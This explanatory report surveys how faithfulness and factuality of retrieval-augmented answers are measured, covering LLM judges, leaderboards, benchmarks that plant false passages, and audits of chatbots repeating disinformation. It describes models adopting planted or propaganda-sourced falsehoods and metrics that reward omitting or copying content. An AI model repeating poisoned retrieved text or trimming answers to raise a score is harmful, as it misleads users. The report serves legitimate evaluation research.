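The judge's prompt makes a large difference to its verdicts. In tests by Jacovi and colleagues, GPT-4o passed 94% of ungrounded answers when the prompt asked for one verdict on the whole response, but only 32% when it had to label each sentence and quote the evidence. The second prompt also raised the share of good answers it wrongly failed from 1% to 17%.

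Ding and colleagues tested 15 automatic detectors on single sentences from summaries. They took documents from FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark of summaries that are hard to judge, and wrote new labels for them. After setting aside sentences that needed outside knowledge or had more than one reading, they averaged each detector's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful sentences, so that guessing would score 50%. Nine of the 15 scored below 62%. GPT-5 scored 82.5%, but it missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences, and 30% of the sentences it flagged were faithful. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for this job, missed 74% of the unfaithful sentences.

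People don't always agree either, so no detector can match all of their judgments. FaithBench let annotators call unsupported material "benign" if a reader would accept it from common sense or world knowledge, or "questionable" if the verdict could depend on who you ask. One article described five holes-in-one in a day at the Masters golf tournament, which equalled a record. Its summary credited Camilo Villegas with "scoring two holes-in-one, tying the record". Of four annotators, one called this benign and two called it questionable. Ding and colleagues classed it as fabricated, because the record was for all five shots, not his two.

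Vectara, a company that has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023, developed FaithJudge to address the weaknesses of existing detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge as an LLM judge that draws on a pool of hallucinations labelled by people. According to the abstract, these examples substantially improve the judge's evaluations.

### Reading the leaderboards

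Cheng and colleagues published grounding scores in December 2025 alongside scores for answering from memory and answering with web search. The second and third tests compare the model's answer with a known correct one:

| Model | Grounding (%) | Memory (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
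| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on grounding but only a little over half as high from memory. On these scores, the better choice between them depends on whether the task is summarizing documents or answering quiz questions. The leaderboard's overall score averages these two scores with two others, including one for questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro came first on that average despite coming fourth on grounding.

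By March 2026 the leaders had changed, but they still differed by test. A newsletter by Doroshenko put GPT-5.2 first on grounding with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on memory with 78.93% and on search with 85.56%.

A grounding score of 76% means that, averaged over the judges, 76% of the model's answers responded to the request and had no claim that the judge considered ungrounded. One such claim is enough to fail an answer, so the other 24% isn't the share of claims that were unsupported. The score also includes the judges' mistakes. On the 320 test answers, the two judges passed an average of 78% of the grounded answers and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If they made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model that never wrote an unsupported claim would score about 78%, and GPT-5.2 would already be close to that maximum.

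The rates can't be the same for every model, because o3 scored below 42%, the score this calculation gives a model with no grounded answers. Some of o3's answers may have failed for not addressing the request. Still, a gap of a few points near the top could easily come from the judges. Readers also can't compare these scores with the first leaderboard's, where the best model got 83.6%, because the judges and their instructions have changed, although the prompts are the same.

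### When a correct source isn't enough

Even when a passage is accurate, it can be hard for the judge to decide whether it supports a claim. Suppose the bridge answer also contained the claim "It opened between the two world wars". The archive page gives the year as 1931, but a reader has to know when the wars were to see that the claim follows.

That puts the claim in Ding and colleagues' Out-Dependent category. They treat a sentence as supported if the document alone entails it, even if the document never states it explicitly. For example, an article about a city chosen to host the 2021 athletics championships without a bidding process mentions that the same thing happened in 2007. This supports the summary's statement that 2021 was not the first time.

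People often fail to notice that they are using outside knowledge. One article described the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and its summary referred to the 2014 shortlist. All of FaithBench's annotators accepted this, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it Out-Dependent because a reader has to find out which year was the 46th.

With this category, an evaluator can report a range of scores instead of hiding the choice of whether to count claims that need outside knowledge. With the claim about the wars added, the bridge answer has six claims. The passage alone supports four, and a fifth needs outside knowledge. A strict evaluator would give the answer 4/6, or 0.67, and a lenient one 5/6, or 0.83. Publishing both figures shows the reader how much the score depends on that choice. However, Ding and colleagues assume in their definitions that the document and outside knowledge never conflict,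 so the definitions don't settle what to do when the document is wrong.

A yes-or-no verdict cannot record partial support. Splitting the claim about Villegas would help, since the article supports "Villegas scored two holes-in-one" but not "his two holes-in-one tied the record". Some sentences are hard to split, though. Another summary in Ding and colleagues' data says a factory relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". Its source article supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. The researchers label such sentences Ambiguous and record the verdict for each reading.

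#### Supported answers to the wrong question

If the user asks how long the bridge is and the model replies that it is made of steel, the support score F is 1. Ragas therefore has a separate score for relevance. It uses a language model to write questions that the answer would fit, then measures how close they are in meaning to the user's question. "The bridge is steel" would lead to questions about materials, so it should get a low score. An invented length would lead to the right question and get a high score, because the relevance score by design doesn't measure whether the answer is true. It is also less reliable than the support score, agreeing with annotators 78% of the time.

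The judges in FACTS Grounding also check whether an answer addresses the request. If it doesn't, the answer fails, however well the document supports it. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

#### Passages that don't contain the answer

If the archive page doesn't give the bridge's length, the model can't produce an answer that is both supported and useful. It might say that the page doesn't give the length, which is the honest response, but a support score may have nothing to measure because a bare refusal contains no claims about the bridge and F becomes 0/0. It might give a length from its parametric knowledge, which could be true but would score poorly because the page doesn't support it. Or it might give other facts from the page, which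 would score well.

Ragas also scores the retrieved text, but the score measures how much of the text is relevant, not whether it is enough to answer the question. A language model picks out the sentences that could help answer the question, or returns "Insufficient Information" if it finds none or judges that the text can't answer it. The score is the number of sentences picked out divided by the number in the text. A 20-sentence page that gives the bridge's length in one sentence would score 0.05, while a single sentence describing the bridge as "unusually long" might score 1, although nobody could answer the question from it.

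*ragR* (2026), a version of these metrics for the programming language R, measures the precision of the retrieved text separately from its recall, so a developer can see whether the search returned irrelevant text or missed relevant text. Combined with the support score, these measures help the developer tell whether the problem is the search, because the retrieved text is incomplete, or the model, because its answer goes beyond text that is complete.

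The agreement figures above mostly don't cover passages that fail to fully answer the question. Es and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to write questions that the page could fully answer. The annotators for FACTS Grounding wrote requests that the document could satisfy, and Ispas and colleagues mainly used cases where the model had the right passage, so that they could attribute any error to the model. These choices make sense for testing a model or a judge on its own, but a deployed system sometimes retrieves the wrong page, and a judge may do worse when the answer is missing.

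### Raising the score without a better answer

The formula for F has no term for what an answer leaves out. If the model deletes the sentence about the mayor, its score rises from 4/5 to 4/4. But if the mayor did cut the ribbon and the reader would have liked to know, the deletion makes the answer worse. The FACTS rule creates a stronger incentive to omit such sentences, because one true but unsupported remark makes the whole answer fail.

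Jacovi and colleagues measured part of this effect by comparing scores before and after they disqualified evasive answers. Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. These drops probably understate how much models left out, because an answer was disqualified only if all three judges agreed that it failed to address the request. An answer that gave two of the document's four main points could easily pass.

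Vectara's hallucination rate covers only the articles that a model summarized, so a model that refused the difficult ones could look more reliable than it is. For that reason, Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarized alongside its hallucination rate.

A model can also score well by copying, at least in principle. A passage always entails its own sentences, so a model that pastes in the archive page gets an F of 1 without having understood anything. How much copying helps in practice is harder to establish, but Ding and colleagues' results suggest that staying close to the source is safe. One of their labels is for sentences in which every event and relation has an equivalent in the document, and these are mostly paraphrases. When GPT-5, with access to web pages, kept only the sentences it gave this label, it kept more than 60% of all the sentences, and fewer than 4% of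 those it kept were hallucinations. Across the whole dataset, about 15% of sentences were unfaithful. These results show that models would benefit from copying, but not that they copy in order to score well.

### Tasks that need support and tasks that need truth

For some requests, the user wants an answer that the source supports, whether or not the source is correct. A tenant who asks for a summary of a lease needs to know what it says, even where a court would refuse to enforce it, and someone who asks what a study found should get its result even if later work has overturned it. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, note that an evaluator needs only the source to check a summary, but needs a correct answer for comparison to check a response to an open question.

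Even for the lease, the evaluator has to check that the summary includes the important clauses, as well as scoring its claims for support. A summary that omits the penalty for leaving early can cost the tenant money even if the lease supports every claim in it.

For a factual question, support from the documents is a stand-in for truth. Es and colleagues describe their scores as "proxies for correctness", for use when nobody has written reference answers. FACTS Grounding contains factual questions as well as questions about what a document says. In one prompt, the user supplies a document about court rulings on medical marijuana and asks what the First Circuit concluded, so an answer that matches the document is probably all the user needs. In another, the user supplies a list of money-saving tips for students and asks for "some tips on saving money". That user presumably wants tips that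 work, but the benchmark checks only whether they are on the list.

Whether source support is a good enough stand-in for factual truth depends on the retrieved text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context.

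## When the retrieved document is wrong

If a RAG system retrieves only the tourist leaflet, a model that sticks to it will give 1932 as the bridge's opening year, and the answer will pass a grounding check. How someone might catch the mistake depends on how the document came to support a false claim.

### How documents come to support false claims

The leaflet's date may be a simple error, such as a misprint. A second document would probably reveal it, since another writer is unlikely to make the same mistake.

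Outdated text was true when someone wrote it. A 2015 page that gives the bridge toll as £2 supports the claim that the toll was £2 in 2015, which is still true. The error comes when a model drops the date and answers "The toll is £2". A newer page would fix this if the model accepted it, but *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that passages change models' answers more easily for facts that stay the same than for facts that change over time or are in dispute. So new information seems less likely to change a model's answer about something like a toll, even though that is where the model most needs it.

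Satire and marketing can mislead a model that takes them literally. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Wu, Wu and Zou presume in *ClashEval* (2024) that the search had retrieved erroneous or satirical pages. An entailment model could rate "people should eat rocks" as supported by a joke article, although the writer didn't mean it. A brochure that describes a hotel as "steps from the bridge" could cause a smaller error of the same kind.

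Some people plant falsehoods deliberately. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes fake local news sites created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. Leading chatbots repeated fabricated stories from such sites in a third of their responses. Checking a second document helps less in these cases, because whoever plants a story can publish it on many sites.

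Copying can have the same effect without any intent to deceive. Suppose two guidebooks each get one date in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a given date only one time in a hundred. If the second book copied its dates from the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement is no further evidence that a date is right. Sourcing is circular when a claim's apparent confirmation traces back to the claim itself.

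### Altering documents to see what models do

To study these failures, researchers usually alter a document themselves, so that they know which fact is false, then check whether a model repeats it. The early results seemed to conflict. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts that Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages in 2021 and found that models still tended to answer from memory. Xie and colleagues later showed that this happened because the swaps were crude, and that models readily accepted false evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

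*ClashEval* measured how the size of an error in a document affects models' answers. Wu and colleagues wrote more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, recent news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the documents, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names to three different degrees. "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". Six models answered each question with and without the document.

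When GPT-4o answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Models adopted an altered fact less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer, and less often the further the altered fact was from the truth. For example, GPT-4o repeated a document's false claim that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee in 1965. When the document gave the year as 1899, GPT-4o answered 1975, as it had without the document, but the correct year was 1976.

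Wu and colleagues also tried adding four related documents to each question. GPT-4o then adopted the false value in 38% of the cases where its answer without documents had been correct, down from 58% with one document in the same comparison. These rates come from documents the researchers had deliberately altered to contain errors, so they don't show how often a deployed system repeats errors.

### Opposite scores for the same answer

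Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) also gave models false passages in *FaithEval*, but they counted repeating the falsehood as correct. They took about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions and had a language model write a long passage for each, arguing for a wrong option, such as that wood is magnetic. They told the models being tested to use only the information in the passage.

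Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the false passage, it scored 47.5%, which Ming and colleagues present as a sharp decline. But the first figure is the share of answers that were true, and the second is the share that gave the false answer supported by the passage. A model that ignored every passage and answered all the questions truthfully would have scored close to zero on the second test. It would have failed to follow instructions, since the prompt had ruled out outside knowledge.

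*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) counts the true answer as correct even when its prompt tells the model to put the passage first. If the leaflet appeared in both benchmarks, "1932" would pass *FaithEval* and fail *FutureBench*, while "1931" would do the reverse. Neither benchmark is mistaken, but training a model to do well on one would probably lower its score on the other.

*aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests, includes all of *FaithEval* and so also credits a model for strictly following the false premise. *Thomson* (2026) uses only *FaithEval*'s other two tasks, in which the passage lacks the answer or two documents contradict each other. It relates both to legal work, where a model should decline to answer from an incomplete file and point out contradictions in it. But source support and factual truth can conflict even when the passage lacks the answer. *Rethinking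 Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) requires a model to abstain when the passage is insufficient, so a correct answer from memory counts as a failure.

### Prompts that ask for a check

*FutureBench* also shows that a few words in the prompt can make a large difference. Lai and Huang paired each of 3,629 questions about news events with three passages: one with the true answer, one with a planted false answer and one with no answer. They also asked each question without a passage to see what each model already knew.

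One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed when the two conflicted. Another asked it to check the passage's reliability but also gave the passage priority. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, switching from the first prompt to the second raised the share of planted answers that GPT-5.1 repeated from 42.7% to 74.8%, and the share that OpenAI's o4-mini repeated from 33.9% to 87.0%. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

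To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Lai and Huang compared the instructions on 902 questions about more recent events. With the first prompt, o4-mini repeated the planted answer 82.3% of the time. When they gave the passage priority without asking for a check, the rate was 97.3%, and adding the check lowered it only to 95.6%. The prompts also differed in other wording, but the priority rule seems to explain most of the increase.

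A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. Under the checking prompt, GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers about the older events with planted ones, and the third prompt restored 546 of the correct answers. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. But this protection depends on the model knowing the answer. On events after its cutoff, GPT-5.1 repeated 92% of the planted answers even with the first prompt. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. No person checked its grading, although a second model agreed with it on 92% of a sample.

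*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with *ClashEval*, which found that models were less likely to accept absurd values. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout reports of real medical trials with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, a household object or a toxic substance. Nine models then judged whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, relative to the comparison. They mostly answered as if the evidence were sound, even when it favoured heroin. One model decided that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. A prompt that encouraged scepticism raised the rate of "uncertain" answers, but for every model, the absurd treatments added less than 13 percentage points to that rate on average.

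The difference may arise because Mo and colleagues asked what the given studies showed, while *ClashEval* asked for the fact itself. "Higher" can be an accurate report of a fraudulent study, but a patient who reads it as medical advice would still be in danger. Mo and colleagues suggest that a model should question improbable evidence as a healthcare provider would, though they don't say how improbable the evidence must be.

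### Follow, override or report

A model that has the leaflet in its input and the right date in its parametric knowledge can respond in three ways:

| Response | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | "It opened in 1932." | The leaflet's date, with no sign that it may be wrong |
| Override | "It opened in 1931." | The true date, with no sign that the leaflet disagrees |
| Report | "The leaflet gives 1932, but I recall 1931." | Both dates, and a reason to look further |

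When a model can give only one answer, following the retrieved document is often the best policy, because the document tends to be more accurate than the model's memory. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with the correct document. If it always followed the document and was wrong whenever the document was, it would still answer more questions correctly than from memory as long as fewer than about half the documents were wrong.

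*When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (Tay, 2025) argues that academics want a search tool's answer to match its source, even if the source is wrong, because they can then check the citation. Tay mentions a user who found that a tool had relied on a paper with false statements in its abstract, but who wasn't unhappy because the mistake could be traced. That works for readers who open the paper. For others, the model could at least attribute the claim to its source, with a phrase such as "according to the leaflet".

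#### Decoding methods that favour the document

Some researchers build the first response into how a model selects each word. A model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source.

Suppose each year is one token, and the model scores "1931" at 2 and "1932" at 1, with no other candidates. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, gives "1931" a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. Adding a bonus of 2 to "1932", the leaflet's date, raises its score to 3 and its probability to 73%.

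A second version varies the bonus. It compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the document and measures how far apart they are with a number D, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The bonus is then

δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D

where δ_min and δ_max are the smallest and largest bonuses allowed. So the method pushes hardest where the document changes the model's predictions most. A third version gives more of the bonus to tokens that seem relevant at that point in the answer.

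Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a document about the Paris 2024 Olympics and a model whose memory favours Tokyo. The bonus corrects an outdated answer in that example, but it would reinforce an error with the leaflet, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two cases.

The NQ-Swap test uses passages in which names or other details have been replaced with false ones, and it counts the passage's version as correct. With the model Mistral-7B, a newer method scored at most 36.1%, while an older one, AdaCAD, scored 73.8%. AdaCAD amplifies whatever difference the document makes to the model's probabilities. It was better at making the model follow the source, which would make it the worse choice for someone who wanted true answers.

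#### Telling the user about the conflict

If the model overrides the document, the user gets the right date only if the model's memory is right, and a user reading the leaflet can't tell whether the model corrected it or misread it. Reporting the conflict avoids both problems. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) is an early paper on what a model should do when its knowledge and the text disagree. It tests whether models can locate the conflict and give both answers when asked.

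Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether newer models point out, without being prompted, that a document conflicts with the answer they would usually give. They chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five of their models usually got right, and had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that also drew on *FaithEval* and another benchmark, only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. GPT-5.4 did so most often. Models that pointed it out were much more likely to keep the right answer, although Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3.6-27B sometimes pointed it out and still gave the document's answer.

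Luo and colleagues also put the documents into realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to notice. When they did object, GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused high-stakes tasks. The plausibility scores came from the models themselves, so experts might rank the documents differently.

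Reporting a conflict has drawbacks too. Models occasionally flagged a conflict when the document was correct, and a user who sees many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. A strict grounding check would also penalize the report in the table, because the leaflet doesn't support "I recall 1931".

### Auditing chatbots that search the web

Outside experiments, no one labels the false documents in advance, so NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, starts from claims it has already judged false. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

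The 35% failure rate comes from a small, deliberately difficult sample. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the claims come from NewsGuard's own catalogue and concern topics that are controversial or often targeted with malicious falsehoods. TechBriefly (2025) reports that each round uses ten claims and three styles of prompt, including neutral questions and leading ones that assume the claim is true. A single claim that every chatbot gets wrong can therefore add ten points to the failure rate.

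Much of the rise from 18% to 35% came from chatbots no longer declining to answer, though they also became less accurate when they did answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), which reposts NewsGuard's text, reports that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. That leaves 51% of responses in the first year and 65% in the second that neither refused nor repeated the claim. When chatbots answered, they repeated the false claim about 26% of the time in 2024 and 35% in 2025. By January 2026, the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), with 11 chatbots and ten new claims.

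An earlier NewsGuard audit found that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues questioned the audit's methods in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2025. In their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They argued that chatbots refer to such sites mainly when reliable coverage is scarce, and objected that NewsGuard had not released the prompts needed to repeat its audit. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading, before models have many corrections to cite, and that it has given researchers newer claims and prompts on request.

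A more recent test had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the monastery, which is in Kyiv, and every chatbot caught the false premise. Across all the questions, the six chatbots did better than the four search engines.

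An unreliable source doesn't always lead to a false answer. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about US elections, 48.2% of which cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard counted citations and disclosures, so 48.2% isn't the rate of false claims, but readers of the other answers lacked information they needed to judge them.

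### Wikipedia's rule and its loops

Wikipedia's editors also had to choose between source and truth. In the mid-2000s, they adopted a policy stating that "the threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". Most editors are anonymous, so nobody can confirm their expertise, and arguments over who is right can go on indefinitely, but any editor can look up whether a reliable publication contains a claim. The rule also kept out people who wanted to publish their own theories.

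Some editors took the slogan to mean that truth didn't matter and that a sourced claim had to stay even if it was plainly wrong. Others replied that it set only a minimum requirement, so editors could still leave out a sourced claim they had good reason to doubt. After a long discussion, editors removed the phrase from the main policy text in 2012 but kept the requirement, so an editor who is sure of a fact still needs a published source before adding it.

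The rule fails when the published source took the fact from Wikipedia. In February 2009, as Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was about to become Germany's economics minister, an anonymous editor added "Wilhelm" to his long list of given names on German Wikipedia. Several newspapers and websites printed the extra name. When other editors asked for evidence, someone cited a Spiegel Online article that had repeated the error. The hoaxer then explained the trick on the media blog BILDblog. The Wikipedia entry would have passed a support check, because the cited article did contain the name. The cartoonist Randall Munroe later called this kind of circular sourcing "citogenesis".

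AI-written text can create the same kind of loop. In March 2023, James Vincent reported in *The Verge* that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had wrongly told a user that Google had shut down its rival, Bard. Bing cited a real news article about a tweet that showed Bard claiming it had been shut down. Bard had based that claim on a joke in an online forum, where someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure.

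Propaganda sites are another possible source of such loops. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles as propagandists use generative AI to write them, and Dataconomy reports that some chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit linked to Pravda network sites as sources. Neither report traces an AI-written claim from a site to a chatbot's answer, so this evidence for a loop is weaker than in the Bing case.

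## Measuring truth with reference answers and fact-checks

Most published scores for factual truth measure support from a more trusted source. Someone chooses a reference, such as an answer key, an encyclopedia or a set of search results, and counts the claims it supports. Similarly, an evaluator who doubts the leaflet's date for the bridge can look it up in the city archive. The evaluator learns only that the archive supports "1931", and decides that the archive deserves more trust than the leaflet.

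Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, apply this procedure openly. They scored answers from ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate science, for both source support and truth. For both scores, GPT-4o split each answer into claims and judged whether the evidence supported them, and only the evidence differed. They measured source support against the passages in ClimateGPT's input. To measure truth, they searched for each claim in the whole collection of climate documents from which those passages came. The passages supported 30% of the claims, and the collection supported 61%.

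Thulke and colleagues treat the 61% as a lower bound on the share of true claims. They found that several of the claims that failed were true, but either the collection had no evidence for them or the search had missed it.

### Questions with one right answer

An answer key is the simplest kind of reference. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which has a key for 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). For each question, one person wrote the question and answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500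 of the questions, so for most of the test, a "correct" answer is probably one that Wikipedia supports.

An LLM judge compares each model's answer with the key. An answer is correct if it contains the key's answer and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the key, even if it is hedged. Anything else, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted. The judge doesn't look anything up. A recent version of its prompt, in *Cortex* (2026), tells it to grade the answer "against the gold target", meaning the key.

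Wei and colleagues combine two percentages into one score. If c is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and a is the share it answered correctly out of those it attempted, then

F = 2ca / (c + a)

In 2024, GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and answered 38.2% of the full set correctly, for an F-score of 38.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% of the full set correctly but declined to answer 35%. It was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, which raised its F-score to 35.0%.

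Scores have risen since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of questions correctly from memory on a revised version of the test, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the revised version, reports near-perfect results when models can search the web. That is partly expected, because a search can find the pages that the question writers used.

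A reference answer can show that a model answered a question incorrectly, but not why. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, argue that leading models have stored nearly all the facts that such questions ask for but often fail to recall them. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these failures from errors on facts the model never learned.

### Checking long answers against Wikipedia or the web

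Nobody can write a key that lists everything true that a biography might include. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore used English Wikipedia as the reference. They prompted three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a model's attempt to split each biography into claims. Other annotators removed irrelevant claims and checked the rest against Wikipedia. The score for one answer y is

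f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the list of claims in the answer, C is the reference, and the sum counts the claims a in A that C supports. A model's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts it answered. Ragas uses the same fraction, but with the retrieved passages as C.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-based system Perplexity 71.5%. Scores were lower for less well-known people and for claims later in a biography. Models now score much higher, according to O'Connor's lecture slides *Factuality* (2025).

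Min and colleagues chose to measure support rather than "a single global truth" because they think a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of their method, lists the same assumptions.

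In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, 13 conflicted with a sentence in Wikipedia. Annotators judged another seven unsupported after reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention something it would be expected to include. One of these claims, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, could easily be true.

In one case, Wikipedia wrongly stated that a film brought the director Sajid Nadiadwala "various" debut awards, while a Wikipedia table correctly showed only one. Perplexity repeated the false claim, and the annotators rejected it because of the contradiction. Without the table, they would probably have accepted it.

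Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, which retrieve Wikipedia passages for each claim and have a language model judge it true or false. For each system, the best checker came within two percentage points of the human score. It could still have misjudged more than 2% of the claims, because false claims it passed and true claims it failed can cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a weaker model did, but most of its errors were passing unsupported claims. The weaker model's errors were more balanced, so its total was closer to the human score for two of the three systems.

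SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) instead checks claims against Google Search results. According to Bang and colleagues, it originally used GPT-3.5 as its language model. The web covers far more than Wikipedia, but it also contains the planted stories and circular sources that the previous section described.

*FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia to save money and found that this made very little difference. Its counts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The second correlation may be lower because some claims have evidence on the web but not in Wikipedia. Two counts can correlate well even when one is consistently higher, so these figures don't show that the checkers gave the same verdicts.

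Like the Ragas score, FActScore does not penalize omissions, so SAFE's results include a measure called F1@K. If an answer has n claims and the reference supports S of them, its precision is S/n. Its recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. F1@K combines precision and recall with the same formula as SimpleQA's F. With K set to 64, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. Claude 3 Haiku scored 73.5 despite a precision of 92.8%, which suggests that its typical answer had about 40 supported claims.

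### One answer key, two standards

Keys like SimpleQA's are usually a few words long, but a model may answer in several sentences. Suppose the key for the bridge question is "1931" and the model answers, "It opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry." The key doesn't mention the ferry, so the result depends on whether the judge checks the answer for support in the key or for truth.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters. They took 300 questions from three well-known datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, which gave 900 answers. The researchers define two ways to label an answer a, given the key R:

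y_faith = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c

y_fact = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and checkable but false

A label of 1 means "hallucination". The symbol ⊨ means "supports", ⊭ means "does not support", and ¬c is the denial of c. So y_faith is 1 for any unsupported claim, while y_fact is 1 only for claims that are false or that the key contradicts. The answer about the ferry gets a 1 under y_faith and a 0 under y_fact. "It opened in 1931 and is made of wood" gets a 1 under both.

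One person labelled all 900 answers for y_fact, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. They first compared each answer with the key, then looked up any claim it didn't settle in places such as Wikipedia. So even the human labels for truth depend on support from references the annotators trusted.

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers with different prompts. What can be called the support prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the key contradicted or didn't support, and ruled out outside knowledge. The truth prompt told the judge that a detail missing from the key was not a hallucination unless it was false. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B, where the annotator had accepted 147 answers and flagged 153:

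| Method | Accepted answers it flagged | Flagged answers it missed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 144 | 0 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, truth prompt | 40 | 17 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 28 | 18 | 0.69 |
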